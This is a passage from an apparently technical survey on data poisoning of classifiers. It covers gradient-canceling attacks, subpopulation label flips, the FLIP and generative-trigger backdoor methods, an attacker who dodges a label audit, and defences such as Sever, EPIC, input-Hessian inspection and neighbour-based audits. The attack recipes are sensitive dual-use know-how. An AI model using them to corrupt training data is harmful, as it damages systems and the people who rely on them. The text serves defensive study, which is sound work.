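An attacker can even make a vanishing gradient the goal. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from the weights $w^*$ that the attacker wants the learner to end up with. The attacker adds $\epsilon$ poisoned examples for every clean one and tries to satisfy

$$\bar g_c(w^*)+\epsilon\,\bar g_p(w^*)=0 ,$$

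so that the learner has no reason to leave $w^*$. Their gradient-canceling attack copies some clean examples, computes the left-hand side at $w^*$, adjusts the copies' inputs to make it shorter, and repeats. The learner then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. The closer the attacker gets this gradient to zero, the better the attack should work.

Whether it can reach zero depends on the amount of poison. In binary logistic regression, suppose the target model gives a poisoned example's supplied label log-odds of $t$. The inner product of $w^*$ with that example's gradient is then $-t/(1+e^t)$. This is lowest at $t\approx1.278$, where it is about $-0.278$, so the poison can offset at most $0.278\,\epsilon$ of the clean data's inner product. The attacker therefore needs

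$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\max\!\left(\frac{w^*\cdot\bar g_c(w^*)}{0.278},\;0\right).$$

Lu and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient for binary logistic regression if the attacker can use any inputs. For neural networks, or if the inputs have to be valid images, they prove only that it is necessary. An attack below the threshold can't reach the target weights, but one above it may still fail.

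The toy filter shows how much the choice of target matters. Any negative weight lowers its accuracy to 10%, but the threshold rises steeply with the size of the weight.

| Target weight | Honest gradient at the target | Threshold $\tau$ | Messages to add to the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.40 | 0.014 | 3 |
| −0.10 | −0.42 | 0.153 | 31 |
| −2.20 | −0.80 | 6.3 | 1,263 |

An attacker can reach the first target with three messages labelled "spam" that have a feature value of about −99. The filter settles at a weight of −0.01, where the gradients of these three messages add up to about +80.5 and cancel the −80.5 from the 200 clean messages. At that weight, it misclassifies 90% of the original messages. If the feature can only be $\pm1$ and the attacker can only flip labels, the same damage takes 81 flips.

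The threshold also limits how confidently wrong the model can be. By the convexity inequality from the discussion of steered models, $w^*\cdot\bar g_c(w^*)$ is at least the clean loss minus $\ln 2$. To give the target the steered model's clean loss of 1.609, an attacker would have to add at least 3.3 times as much poison as there is clean data.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack with target weights from a method that damages a model by overwriting its weights directly. For logistic regression on MNIST, the target's accuracy was 70.9 points below the clean model's 92.4%. Adding 3% poisoned images lowered accuracy by 23.0 points, and adding 10% lowered it by 63.8. The threshold for this target was 1.15 by the two-class formula and about a quarter of that by the strict ten-class version. The attack therefore did most of its damage well below the threshold, which determines only whether the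 attacker can reach the exact target weights. On CIFAR-10, adding 3% poison lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer network by 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 and 6.0 for two earlier attacks.

These attacks optimised the images but not the labels, and they allowed impossible pixel values. When Lu and colleagues restricted the pixels to the range found in the clean data, the damage to logistic regression at 10% poison fell from 63.8 points to 26.8. An attacker who can only flip labels has even less freedom to cancel the gradient, but the result still shows that a small gradient is not evidence of safety.

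### Why equal shifts do unequal harm

The gradient shift, the poisoned gradient minus the clean one, is a better measure because it isolates the attacker's influence. But its length doesn't determine the harm either, since a shift of the same length moves the weights much further along a flat direction of the loss surface than along a steep one.

Let $w_0$ be the weights that minimise the clean loss, and let $H$ be the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the clean loss curves in each direction. Near $w_0$, the honest gradient is approximately $H(w-w_0)$. If the flips add a shift $\delta$, training stops where the two cancel:

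$$H(w-w_0)+\delta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w-w_0=-H^{-1}\delta .$$

The clean loss at that point is higher than at $w_0$ by approximately

$$\tfrac12(w-w_0)^{\top}H(w-w_0)=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H^{-1}\delta .$$

A shift of length 0.1 along a direction with a curvature of 1 moves the weights by 0.1 and adds 0.005 to the clean loss. The same shift along a direction with a curvature of 0.01 moves the weights by 10 and adds 0.5 to the loss, a hundred times as much. The 0.5 figure is rough, because the approximation assumes that the weights stay close to $w_0$.

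The estimate is reasonable for the toy filter. The curvature at the clean minimum is 0.09 and the shift is 0.08, which gives an estimated increase of 0.036. The actual increase is 0.025.

Rare features can make the loss surface flat in some directions. Suppose a filter codes each word as 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and gives every message a 50% chance of being spam. The curvature for a word's weight is a quarter of the share of messages that contain the word, so it is 0.25 for a word in every message and 0.0025 for a word in 1% of them. If we ignore interactions between words, a gradient shift of a given size adds a hundred times as much loss when it acts on the rarer word. Confident predictions also flatten the surface, because logistic regression's curvature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller at a probability of 99% than at 50%.

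This estimate doesn't depend on the units of the inputs, unlike the length of the gradient. Coding "prize" as $\pm10$ makes the shift ten times as long but the curvature a hundred times as large, and the two effects cancel.

For logistic regression, a defender can calculate the curvature at any given weights without trusting the labels, because the curvature doesn't depend on them. The shift is harder to find because it requires the true labels. The formula is less useful for a deep network, because the loss typically has directions with almost no curvature, where a small shift would imply an enormous movement.

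### The honest gradient on a trusted set

A defender with a trusted set can estimate the flips' remaining effect by computing the gradient on that set at the trained weights. If the learner trained to convergence on clean data from the same source, this gradient should be close to zero. In logistic regression trained on flipped labels, it should be close to the negative of the gradient shift.

For the attacked toy filter, the honest gradient is −0.08. With 100 trusted messages the standard error is 0.03, so the estimate would usually be two to three standard errors from zero. Accuracy on the same messages would not reveal the attack, because it causes no errors. The honest gradient is therefore a more sensitive test of whether the flips influenced the weights, but estimating the harm also requires the curvature. Dividing half the squared gradient by the curvature at the trained weights, 0.148,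 gives 0.022, close to the true increase in loss of 0.025.

Sampling noise is a much bigger problem in a network with millions of parameters. Each parameter adds noise to the estimated gradient, and with a small trusted set, noise may account for most of the gradient's length. A defender can split the trusted set in half and take the inner product of the two halves' gradients. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average it contributes nothing to the product.

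The test can also raise false alarms. A network that overfits correct labels usually has a non-zero gradient on new examples, and so does a model whose incoming data have changed since training. The test can miss a backdoor, as can other tests on ordinary trusted examples.

### Direction and isolation

During training, the gradient's direction is more useful than its length because it shows whether a step on the supplied labels would raise or lower the clean loss. At convergence, direction stops being useful for the same reason as the length ratio, since the average gradients of any two groups that together make up the training set then point in opposite directions. Comparing poisoned with clean examples also requires knowing which are which, as an experimenter does but a defender usually doesn't.

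Some defences look for unusual directions without that knowledge. Lu and colleagues tested one called Sever, which finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it. The defender chooses how many to remove, and in these tests that number matched the amount of poison. For logistic regression on MNIST with 3% poison, Sever reduced the drop in accuracy from 22.8 points to 12.8. With 10% poison, it reduced the drop only from 63.8 points to 59.8.

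In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for examples whose gradients are unlike any others in their class. They studied targeted attacks that make small changes to about 1% of the training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. For the attack to work, the altered images must produce a gradient like the one the test image would have with the attacker's label. In one set of 500 poisoned images used in training from scratch, only 8% were responsible for the attack's success. These images didn't have the highest losses, so removing high-loss examples mostly removed clean ones. But early in training, the gradients of the effective poisoned images moved away from those of their class and from one another.

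Their defence, EPIC, trains normally for a few epochs and then picks a set of representative examples in each class, called medoids, whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the rest. It assigns every example to the nearest medoid and discards any medoid that has no other example assigned to it. It repeats this every few epochs. To save time, it uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the network's last layer. The table compares EPIC with clipping and added noise on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs.

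| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% |
| Clipping and noise | 2% | 80.7% |
| EPIC, with 10% of examples as medoids | 2.3% | 92.5% |

EPIC needs no trusted data and reduces accuracy much less than clipping with noise does. It would also suit the ten-message filter. After training, the flipped message has the lowest loss of the ten, but its gradient is about 4.5, far from the gradients of about −0.5 for the other messages labelled "not spam".

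But most label flips are not isolated. Nearly all the toy filter's flipped messages share their gradients with those exceptions to the "prize" rule, so nothing would lead EPIC to discard them. The 3,970 identical coats in the crafted attack would form a large cluster. Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on altered inputs, not on label flips. They acknowledge that an attacker who produced clusters of effective poisons could get past EPIC, but expect this to be difficult for the attacks they study, which have to disguise small changes to images.

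### Curvature with respect to the input

A different approach measures how the loss changes when the input changes, with the weights held fixed. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, use it to look for backdoors. A trigger $\Delta x$ is a small change to the input that has a large effect on the loss, and

$$L(x+\Delta x)\approx L(x)+\Delta x^{\top}\nabla_xL+\tfrac12\,\Delta x^{\top}\nabla_x^2L\,\Delta x .$$

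If the left-hand side is large and $L(x)$ is small, the loss must have a steep slope or strong curvature in the direction of the trigger. The top eigenvector of the input Hessian, $\nabla_x^2L$, is the direction of strongest upward curvature. For an image model, this eigenvector is an image that a person can inspect.

The Hessian with respect to the weights is much less useful for this purpose. In linear regression it depends only on the training inputs, and a small trigger on a few of them barely changes it. In Granziol and Flynn's experiment with logistic regression on MNIST, a backdoor only slightly increased the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian but substantially increased that of the input Hessian.

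Granziol and Flynn added a tiny cross to the corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0, and labelled those images 0. Test accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.8%, but the cross fooled the poisoned model on 79.8% of the images that both it and the clean model otherwise got right. The cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector. The method was less reliable with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. As they reduced the share of poisoned images, the trigger disappeared from the eigenvector well before the attack stopped working.

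Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, explains how this can happen, using kernel regression as a model of a very wide network. Its predictions are weighted sums of a new input's similarities to the training examples, and similarity fades with distance on a scale $\ell$. Suppose the poisoned examples form a tight cluster at a distance $r$ from a triggered test input, and the cluster dominates the prediction there. If the poison changes the prediction by $\Delta f$, the added input curvature is

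$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2 .$$

The curvature therefore grows with the square of the attack's effect, but it approaches zero as the triggered input gets closer to the poisoned examples. With $\ell=1$ and an effect on the prediction of $\Delta f=0.8$ in both cases, the curvature is 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.0064 at a distance of 0.1.

Real networks may approach this situation because training pulls examples with the same label together in the last layer. In the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poison, Granziol found that images with the trigger were on average three to five times closer to the centre of the attacker's class than clean images from the same original classes. In his experiments, too, attacks became effective at a lower share of poison than was needed to make the trigger visible. In some runs the trigger appeared most strongly in the second or third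 eigenvector, so a defender who checked only the first could miss it.

The test can work with clean or poisoned data, as long as the defender has the model. But it relies on a change to the input that many poisoned examples share, and ordinary label flips have no such pattern. If the toy filter's feature could vary continuously, the 10% attack would lower the filter's input curvature from 0.43 to 0.34, because the flips make the weight smaller.

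## Which attacks succeed while the average loss barely moves?

The average loss weights every example equally, so an attack on a small part of the data can't change it much. The loss also depends on how predictable the supplied labels are, not on whether they are true, so a consistent set of wrong labels may not raise it at all.

### A small group with most of its labels flipped

Suppose the classes are separable and invoices from one supplier, all legitimate, make up 2% of a spam filter's training set. An attacker relabels 60% of them as spam, which changes 1.2% of all labels. By the one-half rule, the best prediction for these invoices is now "spam". A model flexible enough to treat them separately assigns each a 60% probability of being spam, so its average loss on them is $H(0.6)=0.673$ nats. Because they make up 2% of the data, they add $0.02\times0.673=0.013$ nats to the lowest attainable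 average loss on the poisoned data.

| Labels the attacker flips | Share of all labels | Lowest poisoned loss | Clean loss of the same model | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all messages | 20% | 0.500 | 0.223 | 100% |
| 40% of the invoices | 0.8% | 0.013 | 0.010 | 100% |
| 60% of the invoices | 1.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 | 98% |
| 80% of the invoices | 1.6% | 0.010 | 0.032 | 98% |
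| All of the invoices | 2.0% | 0 | No upper limit | 98% |

The uniform attack adds 37 times as much loss as the 60% attack on the invoices, but it reverses no predictions. Flipping 40% of the invoices produces the same poisoned loss as flipping 60%, although the model gets every invoice right at 40% and every invoice wrong at 60%. Past 50%, each extra flip makes the labels more consistent and so lowers the poisoned loss, until at 100% the model can fit the labels perfectly.

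A rise of 0.013 is also easy to miss. In a set of 2,500 messages like the toy filter's, chance variation in the number of hard messages gives the training loss a standard deviation of about 0.013.

The example assumes the model can treat the invoices separately from other mail. A simpler filter might keep accepting the invoices, or start blocking other legitimate mail too.

### Subgroups in real data

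Real networks treat some groups separately. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tested this by adding wrongly labelled examples instead of flipping existing labels. The attacker trains a network on separate data from the same source and uses its internal features to sort images into 100 clusters. The attacker then picks one cluster and adds images of that kind to the training set, all with the same wrong label. The paper measured how much the error rose on new images from the cluster and on everything else.

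One experiment fine-tuned a large pretrained network on CIFAR-10 after adding as many wrongly labelled images as the targeted cluster contained. In the five worst-affected clusters, the error rose by 61.6 percentage points on average, while the error on all other images rose by only 1.3 points. In the worst case, 126 added images, about 0.5% of the training set, raised one cluster's error by 74 points. These are the worst of many clusters, so the error in a typical cluster would rise less. The error also rose less in a small network trained from scratch, by an average of 32.7 points in its five worst clusters.

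Doubling the number of added images barely increased the damage to the large network. No cluster's accuracy fell to zero, even though under the one-half rule, two wrong labels for every correct one should reverse the prediction for the whole cluster. The networks evidently relied partly on what they had learned from other images.

In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), a random label-flipping attack cut an SVM's accuracy on one small cluster to 2.8%. The attack grew weaker as the target group grew, and was much less effective against the whole population.

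Filters based on loss or gradients gave uneven protection. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests on photographs of faces, removing high-loss examples cut the damage to one group from 48 points to zero, but the damage to another group rose slightly, from 24 points to 26. Sever, a filter based on unusual gradients, reduced the damage to those groups to 17 and 18 points.

They also prove a limit on automatic defences. Suppose the data consist of $k$ separate groups and the learner decides each group's label from that group's examples alone. At least one group has no more than $n/k$ of the $n$ training examples. By adding at most that many wrong labels, an attacker can reduce the probability that the learner returns the same classifier as before to less than one half. A person could still identify the wrong labels by looking at the examples.

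### Trucks classified as cars

If a class is rare, an attacker can target all of it. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Harrison Dahme trained a small network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. He relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of all labels) as cars. The network then classified 95.7% of held-out trucks as cars, averaged over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

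Dahme explains this with the bound described earlier. If the attack affects only trucks, accuracy can fall by at most their share of the test data, here 2.7 points. An attack that also harms other classes can lower accuracy further.

The rise in the poisoned loss is similarly limited. Dahme doesn't report losses, but he flipped 48 of the 182 truck labels in the training set, which can raise the lowest attainable loss by at most $0.027\times H(0.264)\approx0.016$ nats.

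Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. If the clean network had recognised nearly every truck, misclassifying 95.7% of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy didn't fall. Either the clean network already got many trucks wrong, or the attacked networks happened to do better on other vehicles. The clean network wasn't much better than a model that always answered "car", which would score about 84%. The largest attack also requires relabelling 192 trucks, more than the training set contained.

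Flipping only 26% of the truck labels was enough, which is also surprising. It probably worked because some trucks sound like cars. When classes overlap, one-way flips can reverse the best prediction at rates well below 50%. Dahme acknowledges that the small number of trucks partly explains the result.

### Flips that install a backdoor

A backdoor can work without harming any natural group of inputs. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* introduced FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), which chooses label flips so that a network trained on unaltered images follows the training path of one trained on images with a trigger.

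The attacker first trains an "expert", a network with an ordinary backdoor, on data that include truck images with the trigger and the label "deer". The attacker saves the expert's weights at intervals. From one set of saved weights, $\theta_k$, the attacker computes two alternative training steps. One uses the expert's own batch and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch without the trigger, gives each image an adjustable mixture of labels, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the mixtures to reduce

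$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2},$$

and repeats this from many saved weights. Finally, the attacker flips the labels of the images whose mixtures most strongly favour a wrong class, and leaves the rest alone.

The next table compares FLIP with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer. Both attacks target a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and use a faint wave pattern as the trigger. Attack success is the share of test trucks with the trigger that the network classifies as deer.

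| Labels flipped out of 50,000 | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Attack success, FLIP | Clean accuracy, random trucks | Attack success, random trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 91.73% | 87.2% | 91.71% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.68% | 99.4% | 90.95% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.87% | 99.8% | 90.04% | 23.0% |

With no flips, the network's accuracy was 92.38%. Both attacks lowered it by almost the same amount, so a defender who measured only that drop couldn't tell a working backdoor from a mostly failed one. The 3% backdoor in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reproduces this attack.

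The training loss would be no more helpful. With ten classes, flipping 3% of the labels can raise the lowest attainable loss by at most 0.20 nats, and most of that rise would be gone by the end of training because these networks trained until they fitted nearly every supplied label.

The attack does affect the direction of the gradient. While optimising the labels, FLIP's designers computed the gradient from unaltered images with the adjustable labels, then compared it with the true-label gradient and the expert's gradient. At first it pointed in nearly the same direction as the true-label gradient. After about 200 batches, it switched abruptly towards the expert's, just as the difference between the two training steps shrank. They observed this while designing the labels, not while training a victim's network on the final flips. A defender would need a network that already had the backdoor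 to make the same comparison.

FLIP doesn't always work. With a trigger of only three altered pixels, 1,500 flips gave 29.9% success. An attacker who knew only a fifth of the training images had 21.8% success with the wave pattern. Flips designed for the 32-layer network worked 98.0% of the time on an 18-layer one, but only 40.2% when the victim retrained just the last layer of a large pretrained network.

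In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) regard this dependence on the victim's architecture as a serious weakness. In their method, the attacker chooses the trigger as well as which labels to flip. The attacker trains an image generator to find a variation that already occurs within each class, such as a background colour, and relabels the images that show it most clearly. The attacker later uses the generator to add the same variation to new images.

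Xu and colleagues relabelled about 225 CIFAR-10 images, 0.5% of those outside the target class. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The flips probably do so little damage elsewhere because, as in the invoice example, a network can easily tell the relabelled images from the others. In these tests, however, the attacker had to give the generator the true class of every image it altered.

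### Looking for the flips in the right features

One way to find flipped labels is to compare each image with similar ones. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, by Dey and Islam, gives each image a suspicion score equal to the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. Which images are nearest depends on the features, the numbers a network uses to represent an image internally.

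AUROC measures how well the test works. It is the probability that a flipped example gets a higher score than a correctly labelled one, and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the results for FLIP labels meant to make the classifier predict "cat" for dogs with the trigger.

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained on other images without labels | 0.967 |
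| Same architecture as the poisoned network, trained on the true labels | 0.995 |

The test, the images and the suspect labels were the same each time. The poisoned network had learned to represent the flipped images like members of their assigned class, so their neighbours no longer looked wrong. The result for true labels rules out the explanation that this kind of network has poor features for the task. A defender couldn't use that version because it requires the true labels, which would make the audit unnecessary.

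The poisoned network's loss identified flipped labels better than its features did, with an AUROC of 0.757, but catching 90% of the flips would still have meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images. Dey and Islam's best audit, which compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class, would have deleted 2,082.

### Better detection, worse protection

Dey and Islam tested whether an audit helped by deleting the suspicious images and retraining the network. Their best audit removed about 6% of the data. When the attack targeted trucks, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.2%. When it targeted dogs, the success rate fell only from 94.7% to 24.3%. The DINOv2 network represents some dogs similarly enough to cats that a wrong label doesn't stand out.

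A higher AUROC didn't guarantee a lower attack success rate. On the dog images, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly above the audit's 0.951. But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the audit.

This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while deletion affects only the top. Suppose 1,500 images have flipped labels and 48,500 have correct ones. One detector ranks 1,940 correctly labeled images above all the flips and the rest below them. Its AUROC is 0.96, but a defender who deletes the top 1,500 images removes no flips. Another detector puts 1,350 flips at the very top and ranks everything else at random. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.95, but the same deletion removes at least 1,350 flips.

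Measures that focus on the top of the ranking were more useful, though Dey and Islam found small reversals there too. One version of their audit ranked the flips better than another, but the attack's success rate afterward was 25.7% rather than 23.0%. This is weak evidence because training runs vary by about that much. The Confident Learning result is much harder to explain by chance.

They also tested an attacker who knew how the audit scored labels and flipped only those that would get a low suspicion score. Their best audit found just 1.4% of these flips, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5%. Avoiding detection also weakened the attacks, which succeeded no more than about 30% of the time in retraining tests, even without a defence. The attacker chose only which labels to flip, not which wrong class to assign, and didn't redesign the attack around the audit, so a more thorough attacker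 might do better.

All these results come from CIFAR-10, one architecture and one working trigger. DINOv2 was trained on web images that resemble CIFAR-10 photographs, and Dey and Islam point out that its features may group images less well in a field such as medical scanning.

### Checks that would expose these attacks

Measuring error separately for each class would expose the attack on trucks. *Poisoned Acoustics* lists this among the controls that catch its label flips. The defender needs enough labelled recordings of each class, including rare ones, but the labels don't all have to be trustworthy. The attack only relabelled trucks as cars, so every recording still labelled "truck" is labelled correctly. The network would misclassify about 96% of the held-out recordings with that label.

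The attack on invoices is harder to detect because most held-out invoices would also have the wrong label. Measuring loss by group could still draw attention to them, since the loss would be 0.673 for invoices and close to zero for other messages. But if the attacker relabelled every invoice, the loss would be close to zero for both groups. The defender would then need correct labels for some invoices and a reason to examine invoices as a group.

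*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts an attack on a group as successful if the model gives the attacker's label to at least a chosen share of the group's members. A defender with trusted labels can directly estimate what share of the group gets that label. A random trusted set of 500 messages would include only about 10 invoices, but that is enough to notice that the model gets them all wrong.

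A defender who doesn't know which group to check can sort the data into clusters, preferably with features from a network that never saw the suspect labels. This takes more trusted data and a stricter threshold. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and the defender checks 10 trusted examples in each of 100 clusters. About one cluster will contain three or more errors by chance, but it is very unlikely that any will contain five or more by chance. The attack may also target a group that doesn't match any of the clusters.

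Retraining without the suspicious examples tests whether their labels were affecting the predictions. The defender needs the training data, the original training procedure, a list of suspicious examples, and enough computing power for another run. The best comparison is a model retrained after deleting the same number of examples at random. If the predictions for a group change only when the suspicious examples are deleted, their labels were probably responsible, and trusted examples can show which predictions are right. A rise in overall accuracy, such as the one Dey and Islam measured, is another warning sign, because deleting good data rarely helps.

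To test for a backdoor directly, the defender has to know or guess the trigger and add it to correctly labelled inputs. The defender also needs a baseline, because a network trained on true labels can make the same errors. In Dey and Islam's tests, such a network classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, compared with 0.1% of trucks as deer. If the defender can't guess the trigger, auditing the labels before training is more practical. On Dey and Islam's hardware, extracting the DINOv2 features and scoring all 50,000 labels added about 8% to the time needed to train the network once.
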